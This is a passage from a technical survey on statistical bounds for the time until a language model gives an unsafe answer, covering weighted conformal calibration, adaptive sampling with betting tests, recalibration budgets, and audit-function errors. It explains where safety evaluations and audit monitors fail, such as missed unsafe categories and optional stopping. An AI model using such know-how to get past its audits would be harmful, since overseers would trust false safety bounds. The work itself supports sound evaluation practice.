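Γ ≤ max(R, r̄ × nM/B),

where r̄ is the average prompt weight in the calibration set. Its expected value is 1, and with R = 5 and 45,000 prompts its standard deviation is at most about 0.01. If nM/B is 10, the largest product is therefore about 10 instead of 50. The evaluator can fix the cap at 11 by never letting πᵢ fall below rᵢ/11, which would rarely change any probability. The margins are then 7.0 points with Hoeffding's lemma and 1.6 with the mean-square version.

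This saving depends on assuming the right deployment distribution when sampling starts. If jailbreaks later turn out to make up half of deployment, each of the 25 jailbreak runs in the example needs a weight of 20.

### When the weights are estimated

An evaluator who sets the generation limits knows the censoring weights but must usually estimate r from a log of user prompts. The bias of α̂_P is then the average of (r̂(X) − r(X))m(X) over stress-test prompts. If the estimated weights average 1, the size of this bias is at most half the average absolute error in the weights, the same bound as for ordinary weighted conformal prediction. In the jailbreak example, an evaluator who believes that 5% of deployment prompts are jailbreaks would use weights of 0.1 for jailbreaks and 1.9 for other prompts. The bound on the bias is 5 percentage points, but the estimate falls only from 5.6% to 4.8%.

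Runs that crash at an unknown rate force the evaluator to estimate both weights, and the relative errors then multiply. If both weights are 30% too low for the same prompts, their product is 51% too low. Errors in opposite directions can cancel. Let e(x) be the estimated product divided by the true one, and ē its average over deployment prompts. If the evaluator divides by the total weight instead of by n, the bias in large samples is at most

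½ E|e(X)/ē − 1|,

with the average taken over deployment prompts.

Published results for estimated censoring weights do not cover the product of censoring weights and importance weights. The finite-sample bound of Yang and Zhao requires calibration and new cases to come from the same distribution. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring*, use the root-mean-square error in the estimated probability of remaining uncensored. Their p-values are valid only asymptotically, and only if the estimated censoring model converges to the true one.

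Double robustness also holds for the product of the two weights, but the condition is more demanding. Coverage is approximately right if either the product is accurate up to a constant or the quantile model of T is accurate. If the quantile model is inaccurate, getting only one of the two weights right is not enough. When the censoring weights are known, it is enough for either r or the quantile model to be accurate.

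Gui and colleagues prove that coverage is approximately right for almost every individual prompt when the quantile model is accurate for all prompts at once. Coverage therefore also holds for any deployment mix of the prompts that Q can produce, even without prompt weights. A model that is accurate only on average over the stress test does not guarantee this, because its errors may fall on prompts that are common in deployment.

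The evaluator must also divide by the total weight, or at least rescale r̂ to average 1. If the quantile model is perfect but every weight is half its true value, dividing by n halves the estimated miscoverage. An evaluator aiming for 90% coverage would then choose τ = 0.2 and get 80%.

### The closest published method

Shin, Lee and Kang (2025), in *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift*, multiply the same two kinds of weight to predict an interval for T. Their method calibrates on cases with an observed event, computes a weighted p-value for each candidate time, and keeps the times whose p-value is above α as the interval. As Yang and Zhao note, the paper has no coverage theorem for the combined weight. Its only formal claim is that the kept times form a single interval.

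That claim does not hold in general. When a candidate time is so late that its score exceeds every calibration score, its p-value is v/(S + v), where S is the total calibration weight and v is the weight of the new case. This p-value increases with time because v does. If S is 100 and v rises from 5 to 20, the p-value rises from 4.8% to 16.7%, so a 90% prediction set would exclude some times and then include later ones. Shin and colleagues end the interval at the first time the p-value falls to α, which can discard later times needed for coverage. A one-sided lower bound avoids the problem because a suitable score makes the p-value rise with time throughout.

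Their simulations estimated both weights, using a random forest for the prompt weight and limiting the forest's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Across 16 settings with covariate shift and a 90% target, coverage ranged from 89.0% to 96.0% with the product weights and from 69.7% to 91.9% with the censoring weights alone.

Covariate shift cannot explain all of that difference. The shift in these simulations can lower the coverage of any fixed prediction rule by at most about 16.5 percentage points (the total variation distance between the two covariate distributions). The method with 69.7% coverage must therefore have had coverage of at most about 86% even without the shift. The 69.7% figure comes from simulations with 800 cases, but Shin and colleagues report no-shift results only for 300.

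They also used 1,546 breast cancer patients from Rotterdam to make predictions for 686 patients in a German study. Coverage was 93.3% with both weights and 83.6% with censoring weights alone, but they could measure it only for the 44% of German patients with an observed event. Overlap also failed because grade 1 tumours made up 11.8% of the German cases and none of the Rotterdam ones, so no weighting of the Rotterdam data could represent those patients.

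### Responses from a proposal model

An evaluator can also make failures more common by drawing responses from an altered model, as in importance sampling for a single generation. If v(y) is the importance weight of response y, the weight for k independent generations is v(y₁) × … × v(y_k). Its mean is 1, but its second moment is the k-th power of the second moment for one generation.

| Generations | Second moment, if it is 1.2 for one generation |
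|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 9,100 |
| 100 | 8.3 × 10⁷ |

The effective sample size is roughly the number of runs divided by this second moment, so 83 million runs of 100 generations are worth about one run from the original model.

Even a moderate proposal can have a second moment of 1.2. Suppose the original model fails once in 1,000 generations and the proposal fails 17% of the time, and both have the same distribution of responses within the safe group and within the unsafe group. The second moment is then about 1.2. The original model produces 100 generations without a failure 90% of the time, while the proposal does so in about one run in 100 million. A proposal that fails half of the time has a second moment of about 2, which grows to about 10³⁰ after 100 generations.

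The evaluator can drop the weights of generations after the first failure, because those weights average 1. This lowers the variance, but it still grows by a factor of about 1.2 per generation. In the example with the 17% proposal, the evaluator needs about 30 million runs to estimate the probability of a failure within 100 generations to within about a tenth of its value.

Estimating the single-generation rate p and converting it to a time bound takes about 500 responses for the same precision. With an upper bound U on p, the time bound is the largest L for which (1 − U)^(L−1) is at least 1 − α. In the earlier example with 10,000 draws and a weight cap of 10, using the estimate of 0.0001 as U would give L = 1,054 at 90% coverage. The mean-square upper bound of 0.0062 gives L = 17, because uncertainty about failures that the proposal misses also affects the time bound.

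Angell and colleagues make a similar conversion for a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. They approximate the chance of at least one harmful output as a million times one in a million, which is 1. That product is the expected number of harmful outputs, and it approximates the chance of at least one only when it is small. If the queries are independent, the chance here is 63%.

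The conversion to a time bound requires generations from the same prompt to be independent and identically distributed. Suppose an attacker's first attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, and each rewrite adds another 0.001. If the success rate stayed at 0.001, the chance of 100 safe responses would be about 90%, but with the rising rate it is about 0.5%. Weighting each whole run by the product of its response weights can handle such dependence if the evaluator computes each response's probability given the history, though the variance of these products can still grow rapidly. Calibration on censored runs from the original model handles the dependence without response weights.

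The single-generation approach also works under prompt shift. An evaluator can draw one response for each stress-test prompt and average r(Xᵢ)v(Yᵢ)h(Yᵢ), where h is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 otherwise. This average is an unbiased estimate of the population rate p̄ in deployment, and an upper bound on p̄ gives a time bound for a random deployment prompt. Nothing is censored because each prompt gets only one response, but the combined weight can again be as large as the product of the two caps. With caps of 5 and 10, that product is 50, and an estimate of 0.0001 from 45,000 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.0069 and a time bound of 16 generations.

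### Assumptions for a deployment guarantee

The two approaches share most of their assumptions, but calibrating on censored runs requires conditions on the limits, while converting a rate requires conditions on the responses.

| Assumption | Calibration on censored runs | Single-generation rate converted to a time bound |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-test prompts are independent draws from Q, and outcomes for one do not affect another | Needed | Needed |
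| A given prompt has the same distribution of outcomes in both settings | Needed | Needed |
| Q can produce every deployment prompt that can fail | Needed | Needed |
| The evaluator knows the true weights and a cap on their product | Needed | Needed |
| Given the prompt, the limit C is independent of T | Needed | Not needed |
| Every prompt that can fail has some chance of a long enough limit | Needed | Not needed |
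| Predicted quantiles never fall as τ rises, and change continuously | Needed | Not needed |
| The proposal can produce every unsafe response that the model can | Not needed | Needed |
| Generations from one prompt are independent and identically distributed | Not needed | Needed |

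## Evaluations that adapt to their own results

Most of the guarantees so far require the evaluator to fix the limits, the sampling probabilities and the sample size before seeing any results. Evaluators rarely work this way. They spend more effort where early answers look worrying, and they tend to stop when the results look good.

| What the evaluator does | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Ends a prompt's run at its first unsafe output | None, because T is then known |
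| Sets each limit from the prompt's text alone | None, if the evaluator knows the probabilities |
| Extends or cuts a run after seeing its outputs | Biases the estimate if those outputs predict T |
| Stops the whole evaluation when the bound looks good | Makes a false claim more likely than δ |

Calibration with limits set in advance already allows for the harmless cases in the first two rows. The other two can go badly wrong.

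### Letting outputs decide how long a run lasts

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 prompts that look alike before sampling. After ten generations, 200 of them have produced a borderline answer, and none has produced an unsafe one. Of those 200, 40% would fail by generation 100, compared with 2.5% of the other 800, so the true failure rate is 10%.

To reduce the human reviewers' work, the evaluator continues all the non-borderline runs but only a random 50 of the borderline ones. Each group produces about 20 failures, for a total of about 40 among 850 completed runs. The estimated failure rate is about 4.7%, less than half the true rate.

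Continuing borderline runs more often than others has the opposite effect. If the evaluator continues every borderline run and a quarter of the rest, the 400 completed runs contain about 85 failures, and the estimate is 21%. Weights based on the prompt's text cannot correct either error, because the text does not show which runs turned borderline.

### Stopping when the bound looks good

Suppose an evaluator wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that a model's unsafe-event rate is below 1%. If they fix the sample size in advance, they need 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three.

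An evaluator who recalculates the bound after every run gives the model several chances to pass. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the model has a 5.0% probability of passing at run 299 with no failures. The chance of passing later adds 2.6 points at run 473 with one failure, 1.8 points at run 628 with two, and 1.4 points at run 773 with three. By run 773, the probability of a false claim is 10.7%, more than twice the stated 5%, and it keeps growing with further runs.

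PAC bounds for a fixed sample size have the same weakness. Hultberg and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a margin designed for a single sample size will almost surely fail at infinitely many sample sizes if calibration data accumulate forever.

### Recording the sampling probabilities

An evaluator can let results guide the sampling and still get an unbiased estimate if they fix each sampling probability before seeing the outcome it applies to, record it, and never let it fall below a set minimum.

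In the example with borderline answers, each borderline run had a 25% chance of continuing, so each failure in those runs gets weight 4. The estimate is then (20 × 4 + 20)/1,000, or 10%, which is correct. If the evaluator decides several times whether to continue a run, a failure's weight is 1 divided by the product of the probabilities of continuing at each decision before it. A failure before the first decision has weight 1. If the evaluator had cut every borderline run, weighting could not have corrected for the missing failures.

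For a general version, let πₜ be the probability of following prompt t up to its proposed bound. The evaluator may choose πₜ using the prompt and every earlier result. The weighted error is

Zₜ = 1/πₜ if the evaluator follows the prompt and it fails before its bound, and 0 otherwise.

Given the past, the chance of following the prompt cancels the weight, so the mean of Zₜ is m, the true miscoverage for a new prompt. The running total of Zₜ − m is therefore a martingale, meaning its expected next value, given the past, is its current value. Earlier results can change the next term's variability but not its mean.

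As before, prompts must be independent draws from the target population, or be reweighted to match it, and a prompt's outcome must not depend on how the evaluator treated earlier prompts.

### Betting and Ville's inequality

An unbiased estimate does not by itself permit optional stopping. For that, statisticians use a test based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that miscoverage is below α. After t prompts, the gambler's wealth is

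Wₜ = (1 + λ₁(α − Z₁)) × … × (1 + λₜ(α − Zₜ)).

The stake λₜ may depend on all earlier results but not on prompt t. It must lie between 0 and 1/(γ − α), where γ is one divided by the floor, so that wealth never becomes negative.

If the miscoverage rate m is α or more, each factor has an expected value of 1 + λₜ(α − m), which is at most 1, so the gambler cannot expect to make money. A non-negative process that starts at 1 and is never expected to increase is the simplest kind of e-process.

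By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a process ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/δ, or at some final date if that never happens. Average wealth at that point is still at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the gambler has reached 1/δ with probability at most δ. This holds however late the final date is. The evaluator can therefore check after every prompt and claim miscoverage below α as soon as wealth reaches 1/δ.

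With α = 1% and δ = 5%, suppose the evaluator follows every prompt. At the maximum stake, each safe run multiplies wealth by 1/0.99, and wealth reaches 20 after 299 runs. A fixed-size test needs the same number, so the option to stop at any time requires no extra runs if no run fails. But a single failure reduces the gambler's wealth to zero. At half the maximum stake, wealth grows more slowly, but each failure only halves it. A gambler can also divide the money between the two stakes.

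| Method | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample size | 299 | 473 |
| Maximum stake | 299 | Never succeeds |
| Half the maximum stake | 595 | 734 |
| Half the money on each stake | 352 | 871 |

For a time bound, the evaluator runs one wealth process for each candidate quantile level τ. The bound comes from the highest level for which that level and every lower one have passed. The evaluator doesn't need a union bound over levels, for the same reason as in fixed-design calibration.

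### What the probability floor costs

The floor limits the stake, which slows the test. With a floor of 10%, a prompt without an observed failure multiplies wealth by at most 1/(1 − α/10), so the evaluator needs 2,995 prompts to certify a rate below 1% even if nothing fails.

If the evaluator follows every prompt with probability 10%, this takes about 300 followed runs, as before. If the evaluator instead always follows half of the prompts and follows the others with probability 10%, the test needs the same 2,995 prompts but about 1,650 followed runs. The number of prompts doesn't fall because the gambler sets the stake before the next prompt arrives, so the lowest possible probability still limits the stake. A very low sampling probability for one group of prompts can therefore increase the total number of followed runs.

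### Choosing which outputs to label

*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) develops this kind of test for situations where labels are expensive. One of its examples is a safety filter for a chatbot. A classifier scores each answer for risk, the service withholds answers that score too high, and the operator sets the cutoff by paying people to label some of the answers.

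For each new item, a labelling policy sets the probability of labelling it, based on the item and all previous labels, and keeps that probability at or above the floor. The method runs one wealth process for every candidate setting of the filter and moves to a less cautious setting only when the evidence supports it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk stays within its target at all times. In the censored setting, following a run to its bound corresponds to obtaining a label.

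Any labelling policy above the floor gives a valid result, but some need fewer labels. Xu and colleagues look for the policy that makes wealth grow fastest when the operator can label only a share B of the items. They maximize a lower bound on the growth rate and find that the labelling probability should be proportional to the standard deviation of the error, given the item. Suppose half of the items have a 50% chance of error, the other half have a 1% chance, and B is 30%. The policy then labels about 50% of the uncertain items and 10% of the others.

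This rule assumes that the method also uses a predictor of the error. If r̂ is the predicted chance of error for an item and R is 1 for an actual error and 0 otherwise, the method replaces the weighted error with

r̂ + (R − r̂)/q if the operator labels the item, and r̂ if not,

where q is the labelling probability. The average is correct however bad the prediction is, because the two appearances of r̂ cancel on average. A good prediction reduces the variance, and a bad one only slows the test down. Without a predictor, the best labelling probability is proportional to the square root of the chance of error. That matches the variance-minimising rule for dividing a sampling budget when all runs cost the same.

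The printed formula for the growth rate counts part of the variance twice because it adds the full variance of the error instead of only the variance of the error's conditional mean. The formula therefore understates the growth rate, but this doesn't affect the best labelling policy or the guarantee.

Xu and colleagues compared four labelling policies: labelling everything, labelling a random 30%, using a pretrained model's uncertainty estimates to decide what to label, and updating those estimates as labels arrived. They set a risk target of 10%, 95% confidence and a labelling budget of 30%. They ran 100 simulated trials with 2,500 labels each, and trials on ImageNet photographs with 3,000 labels each. For the same number of labels, both uncertainty-based policies got closer to the best safe setting than the other two. On ImageNet, the two uncertainty-based policies performed almost identically,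 so updating the estimates added little.

All the methods exceeded the 10% risk target in fewer than 5% of trials. However, the failures that matter most in safety testing are far rarer than 10%. At a target of 0.1%, informative labels would be much scarcer and the floor would matter more.

### A closed-form alternative

The betting test produces a bound only after running many wealth processes. The anytime-valid margin of Hultberg and colleagues takes only a formula, which is simpler without importance weights. For α up to 50% and at least n₀ calibration points, it is

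1.44 × √(α(1 − α)h/n), where h = 2 ln(log₂(n/n₀) + 1) + ln(π²/(6δ)).

By default, the starting size n₀ is the smallest sample size at which the margin is no larger than α.

With α = 10% and δ = 5%, n₀ is 66. At 1,000 calibration points, the anytime-valid margin is 3.5 percentage points, and the fixed-size formula that Hultberg and colleagues use as a baseline gives 2.8. At 100,000 calibration points, the margins are 0.40 and 0.24 percentage points. The gap narrows, but the ratio rises slowly, from about 1.3 to about 1.7, because the anytime-valid margin shrinks as √(ln ln n / n) and the fixed-size margin as 1/√n. Hultberg and colleagues prove that no margin of this kind can shrink faster than theirs and remain valid at all sample sizes.

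Betting needs fewer calibration points than the closed-form method for very low rates. With α = 0.1% and no failures among the calibration points, the closed-form method needs 7,237 points to give a nontrivial bound, while betting at the maximum stake needs 2,995. The main attraction of Xu and colleagues' method is that the evaluator can change the sampling probabilities in response to results, which the closed-form method does not allow.

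### Bounds for a stream of agent tasks

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* applies adaptive sampling to AI agents that receive one task after another. Its method, PROBE, predicts an upper bound on how many interactions an agent will need to complete each task. Safety evaluators usually want a lower bound on the time to an unsafe event, but censoring creates the same problem in both cases.

Each round goes as follows:

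1. A task arrives, and PROBE issues an upper bound U before the agent starts.
2. The user runs the agent for R interactions and may stop before it succeeds.
3. If the run is unfinished and R is below U, the evaluator chooses a probability π and continues the run up to U with that probability.
4. The result changes both the next bound and the way the evaluator spends the remaining budget.

When a run stops before U without success, the evaluator cannot tell whether the bound was right. Users may well quit because an agent is struggling, so R can carry information about how much longer the task would have taken. This does not bias the estimate, because the evaluator makes a fresh random choice, with known probability, after the user stops.

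PROBE gives each observed miss a weight of 1/π and adds a correction based on ρ, the predicted chance of a miss. With π = 0.25 and ρ = 0.1, the feedback is 0.1 for a task that the evaluator does not continue, −0.3 for a continued task that finishes in time, and 3.7 for one that does not finish in time. If the true chance of a miss is 10%, the feedback correctly averages 0.1, and its variance is 0.36, compared with 0.39 without the correction. After each round, PROBE raises future bounds if the feedback is above α and lowers them if it is below α.

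The evaluator chooses π to reduce the expected shortfall in coverage within an average budget per task, and unused budget carries over to later tasks. This choice relies on a model of completion times, but the guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate.

#### What the guarantee covers

The coverage theorem applies to an average over N tasks, with N fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average chance that a bound held is at least 1 − α minus a shortfall that the evaluator can calculate at the end. The tasks do not have to be independent or come from a stable distribution.

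The guarantee holds only on average across tasks, not for each task separately. A method could reach 90% average coverage by giving an infinite bound to nine tasks in ten and a bound of zero to the tenth. Good average coverage over past tasks also does not guarantee anything about the next one, since the tasks may change. The evaluator cannot stop early based on the results.

The shortfall can also be large. One part of it is

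(√(2γN ln(1/δ)) + ln(1/δ)/3)/N,

where γ is again one divided by the floor on the sampling probability. In the software experiments, the budget was 15 interactions per task and no bound exceeded 300. To be sure that the budget can always cover the minimum sampling probability, the evaluator would need a floor of no more than 15/300, or 5%. With 1,000 tasks and δ = 5%, this part of the shortfall alone is then 35 percentage points.

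Much of this can be avoided. Let mₜ be the chance of a miss on task t, given the task and all earlier results, and let êₜ be the weighted error without the correction. The mean of êₜ is mₜ and its mean square is at most γmₜ, so the mean-square argument used for fixed designs works one task at a time. For any s between 0 and 2/γ chosen in advance, let u = s − γs²/2. The product of the terms exp(u × mₜ − s × êₜ) is a non-negative process whose expected value never rises. Ville's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every N at once,

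average of mₜ ≤ (s × average of êₜ + ln(1/δ)/N)/u.

Suppose the weighted errors average 10% over 1,000 tasks, with γ = 20 and s = 0.0325. This bound limits the average chance of a miss to 28.5%, compared with 44.7% from the inequality in the paper. The new bound also allows optional stopping. It is still wide because many misses could go unobserved with a 5% floor.

#### Results on recorded agent runs

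The main experiments used 10 repetitions of 1,000 tasks. The comparison method, adaptive conformal inference, raises or lowers its bounds after each result and uses the same censoring weights but no correction. One of its two versions counts every task that the evaluator does not follow as an extra miss.

| Method | Coverage (target 90%) | Average bound | Coverage (target 80%) | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
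| Uncalibrated predictor | 81.7% | 80 | 69.8% | 63 |
| Adaptive, without extra misses | 84.2% | 85 | 72.4% | 65 |
| Adaptive, with extra misses | 97.4% | 258 | 91.3% | 192 |
| PROBE | 89.5% | 113 | 79.6% | 80 |

These figures are for software tasks with a budget of 15 interactions each. PROBE came closest to both targets and used slightly less than its budget. At the 90% target, its average bound varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of about 20 interactions. The measured coverage is far better than the theorem guarantees.

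The data are less realistic than the description of the method suggests. In the experiment on software tasks, the outcome was the length of a recorded agent run, whether or not the agent fixed the bug. In a second experiment, on medical document retrieval, the outcome was the number of documents relevant to a query, and no agent searched for them. Only the third experiment, in which one model helped another follow instructions, used actual conversations that continued until success or a limit of 200 turns. None of the experiments measured the time to an unsafe event, although the paper suggests using the method for that purpose.

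### Adaptive trials with censored outcomes

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* cites Wang, Frauen and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Experimentation for Censored Survival Outcomes*. They study clinical trials that compare two treatments, with patients arriving one at a time. The researchers can change the probability of assigning each treatment as results come in, but they cannot control which patients drop out.

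If V₁(x) and V₀(x) measure how uncertain the survival estimates are under each treatment for patients like x, the best probability of assigning treatment 1 is

√V₁(x) / (√V₁(x) + √V₀(x)),

subject to a minimum probability for each treatment. Without censoring, this is Neyman allocation. Censoring increases V, because each patient who remains under observation has to represent others who left.

Suppose patients on either treatment have a 10% risk of dying in each of two periods, and half of those on treatment 1 who survive the first period then drop out. To compare survival beyond the second period, researchers should assign about 55% of patients to treatment 1. An evaluator comparing two language models could use the same rule to decide which one to test on the next prompt.

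Unlike the betting test, this method has only asymptotic guarantees. Wang and colleagues prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples. Their confidence intervals allow optional stopping, but these also become valid only as the sample grows. If an unsafe event is rare, an evaluator might see too few failures for the approximation to be reliable.

### Sharing an error budget across recalibrations

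Developers also adapt by replacing the system. Each new model version, prompt filter or audit function needs a new calibration, and every calibration has some chance of being wrong. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, calculate that if an operator makes 100 independent calibrations, each with a 5% error rate, the probability that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. Dividing a total error rate of 5% among the 100 calibrations reduces that probability to 4.9%.

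An operator who knows the maximum number of attempts can divide the budget equally among them. Otherwise, attempt r can use 6/(π²r²) of it, since these shares never add up to more than 1, however many attempts there are. If the operator certifies a version after a set number of runs that were all safe, later attempts need more runs because their shares are smaller.

| Attempt | Safe runs needed, equal shares for 100 attempts | Safe runs needed, decreasing shares |
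|---|---|---|
| 1 | 757 | 348 |
| 10 | 757 | 806 |
| 100 | 757 | 1,265 |

The figures are for a rate below 1% and a total error budget of 5%. The number of runs grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the error rate.

Discarded attempts must also count against the budget. Suppose a model fails on 1% of runs. A developer tests it on 299 fresh runs and, if any fail, discards the result and tries again with 299 more. Each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, so ten attempts give a 40% chance that at least one does. A developer who reported only the passing attempt would claim 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

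Dubey and Huo require the operator to choose each new version before collecting the data that will certify it. Selecting the best of several versions and calibrating it on the same data makes its miss rate look too low. To choose after seeing the data, the operator must give every candidate its own share of the budget in advance.

After calibration, a single betting process checks whether the system misses more often than its certified limit. The process continues through every replacement without restarting, because each restart would add another chance of a false alarm. If the error budget is δ_e for betting and δ_cal in total for calibration, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_e + δ_cal.

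Dubey and Huo simulated 100 replacements with a total error budget of 10%. A false alarm or wrong certificate occurred in 4.9% of simulations when the calibrations shared an error allowance, and in 99.2% when each calibration used the full 5%. In another simulation, the operator set the allowed miss rate after seeing each outcome, and the false alarm rate was 15% instead of the permitted 5%.

They also replaced a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one in a question-answering system designed to miss the right answer at most 10% of the time. The smaller model missed 8.9% with fresh calibration data but 15.4% with the larger model's threshold. A developer who updates a model therefore can't reuse the old version's time bounds for the new one.

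### When results determine the next prompt

The martingale argument applies when prompts are drawn from a fixed population and results affect only which prompts the evaluator follows. A red team may instead use earlier failures to write or select the next prompt. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) describes a one-step version of this problem, a covariate shift in which the first batch of data determines the distribution of the next input.

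*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extends this to many steps. As in ordinary weighted conformal prediction, the method weights each point by the probability that it was the new one, given the collection of points but not their order. When earlier results affect later prompts, the order matters, so the method adds up the probabilities of all possible orders.

Suppose a red team starts with a jailbreak or an ordinary prompt, each with probability 50%. It then chooses a jailbreak as the second prompt with probability 80% if the first answer was unsafe and 50% if it was safe. Suppose also that the two prompts, in unknown order, are a jailbreak with an unsafe answer and an ordinary prompt with a safe one. Given these answers, the team chooses the jailbreak first and the ordinary prompt second with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the reverse order with probability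 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probabilities of the answers given the prompts are the same in both orders, so they cancel. The jailbreak was therefore the second, new prompt with probability 0.25/(0.10 + 0.25), or 71%, and its score gets that weight.

Twenty calibration prompts and one new prompt can be ordered in about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways, so the general method is impractical. The paper derives faster versions for cases where an algorithm selects its own data. In tests on simulated protein design and active learning, these versions kept their coverage when existing methods did not.

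The conformal method gives a marginal guarantee for the next prompt that the red team selects, whereas the betting test gives an anytime-valid guarantee for a fixed population. The betting test requires only the selection probabilities actually used. The conformal method also requires the probabilities the red team would have used if the same results had arrived in a different order, and the evaluator must repeat the calculation for every possible outcome of the new prompt. An algorithm with a written selection rule can supply those additional probabilities, but a human red team usually can't.

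## When the assumptions fail in practice

All the guarantees so far apply to a randomly drawn prompt. They assume that the audit function's labels are correct and that a given prompt has the same distribution of outcomes in testing as in use. Real evaluations often break these conditions, and the resulting errors can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Errors by the audit function

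Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer once in 10,000 generations, and the audit function wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000. Even if it catches every unsafe answer, the measured rate is 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001, or about 0.0011. That is eleven times the true rate, and ten out of every eleven flagged answers are safe.

False alarms alone cannot invalidate a lower bound on T. If the audit function catches every unsafe answer, the first flag never comes later than the first unsafe answer, so a valid lower bound on the time to the first flag is also valid for T. But false alarms can make the bound far too low. With independent generations at the rates above, they reduce the 90% bound from 1,054 generations to 96.

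Missed events have the opposite effect. If the audit function raises no false alarms but misses half of the unsafe answers at random, the measured rate is 0.00005 and the bound rises to 2,108 generations. The model completes that many generations without an unsafe answer only 81% of the time. The error can be much worse if the audit function misses a whole category, such as harmful instructions in a language it handles badly. A prompt that triggers such answers can produce one on the first generation, yet the audit function may flag nothing however many generations the evaluator samples.

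When an audit function both misses unsafe answers and flags safe ones, the net error depends on the prompt's true unsafe rate p. If the function catches a share s of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the measured rate is sp + f(1 − p), which is below p whenever p exceeds f/(1 − s + f). With s = 0.5 and f = 0.001, this threshold is about 0.2%, so the measured rate is too low for prompts above it and too high for prompts below it.

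*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) gives a general condition for uncensored data. Calibration on wrong labels still covers the correct ones if scores from the wrong labels are at least as likely to exceed any given threshold as scores from the correct labels. For time bounds, where the score is the predicted time divided by the labeled time, false alarms raise the scores and missed events lower them.

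In one of the paper's experiments, the calibration labels for a set of photographs came from a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on 5% of images. Coverage of the majority's label rose from 90% to about 93%. An earlier version of the paper, *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022), simulates ten classes with 5% wrong labels. Coverage rose to about 94% when the errors were random, but fell below 90% when the rarest classes were mislabeled as the most common one. An audit function that labels rare unsafe answers as safe makes the same kind of error.

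The 2022 version also gives a correction for any kind of label error. If the distributions of true and recorded outcomes differ by at most ε in total variation, lowering α by about ε restores coverage. The printed formula raises α instead, which would make coverage worse. The correction helps little with time bounds because errors accumulate over generations. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per generation, 63% of safe runs of 1,000 generations contain a false alarm, so ε would be far larger than any reasonable α.

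*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) adjusts the calibration for random label errors, mainly to avoid unnecessarily large prediction sets.

### Correcting labels with human review

If an evaluator knows the fraction s of unsafe answers that the audit function flags and the fraction f of safe answers that it flags, the true unsafe rate follows from the measured rate q as p = (q − f)/(s − f). When the true rate is low, the evaluator needs a very precise estimate of f. Suppose the true rate is 0.0001, and the audit function flags 10 of 10,000 answers that people have confirmed are safe. The estimate of f is then 0.001, with a standard error of about 0.0003. If s is close to 1, the corrected rate has roughly the same standard error, which is three times the true rate.

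It is better to have people review the flagged outputs. If about 100 in a million answers are unsafe, an audit function that catches 80% of unsafe answers (s = 0.8) and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones (f = 0.001) will flag about 80 unsafe answers and 1,000 safe ones. Reviewers can check all 1,080 and remove the false alarms.

The 20 missed answers are much harder to find because they are scattered among almost 999,000 that the audit function did not flag. A random sample of 10,000 of these contains 0.2 unsafe answers on average. If reviewers find none, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 0.0003 on the missed-event rate, which is three times the true total rate.

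To combine the two reviews, the evaluator weights each unsafe answer the reviewers find by one divided by its probability of review, as in the earlier method for choosing which outputs to label. The estimate is unbiased if the reviewers are right. Small checks of a judge's accuracy cannot replace this review, because even perfect agreement with a human on 200 responses would not rule out an error rate of 1.5%.

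For a time bound, a reviewer can check each flag before the evaluator ends the run, and let the run continue after a false alarm. This raises the bound, but it removes the errors that made the bound cautious. The only errors left are missed unsafe answers, which make the bound too optimistic. To estimate how common they are, reviewers can read every answer in a random sample of the runs that reached their bound without a confirmed failure. If 59 sampled runs contain no missed unsafe answer, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of all such runs contain one. True miscoverage is then at most five percentage points above the miscoverage measured from the labels. At 1,000 generations per run, this check requires 59,000 human judgements.

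### Bounds for selected prompts

In the earlier example population, a tenth of prompts always fail and the rest never do. A bound of 50 generations for every prompt has exactly 90% coverage overall but 0% coverage for the prompts that always fail.

People who use these bounds seldom act on prompts chosen at random. A developer might switch off an expensive output filter for the prompts with the highest bounds. Some of those prompts have high bounds because they are safe, and others because the predictor overestimated their safety, so coverage in this group is often below 90%. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a drug-discovery dataset where more than 30% of the prediction sets that looked promising were wrong, although the nominal error rate was 1%. Selection can also make coverage too high, for instance if it favours prompts with needlessly low bounds.

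Jin and Ren fix this by calibrating only on cases that would also have been selected. Suppose the developer has 2,000 calibration prompts with known T and removes the filter for the 50 of 1,000 new prompts with the highest predicted times. For each selected prompt, the developer finds the calibration prompts that would have made the top 50 in its place, which are those with a higher predicted time than the 51st new prompt. There are perhaps 100 of these. Given the selection, the new prompt is exchangeable with these 100, so the developer ranks only their scores and uses the 91st. The resulting bound has at least 90% coverage conditional on selection.

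This requires that the calibration prompts and new prompts be exchangeable, and that the selection rule not depend on the order of the calibration data. The developer must also be able to rerun the rule with a different prompt in place of the selected one, which rules out unrecorded human judgement.

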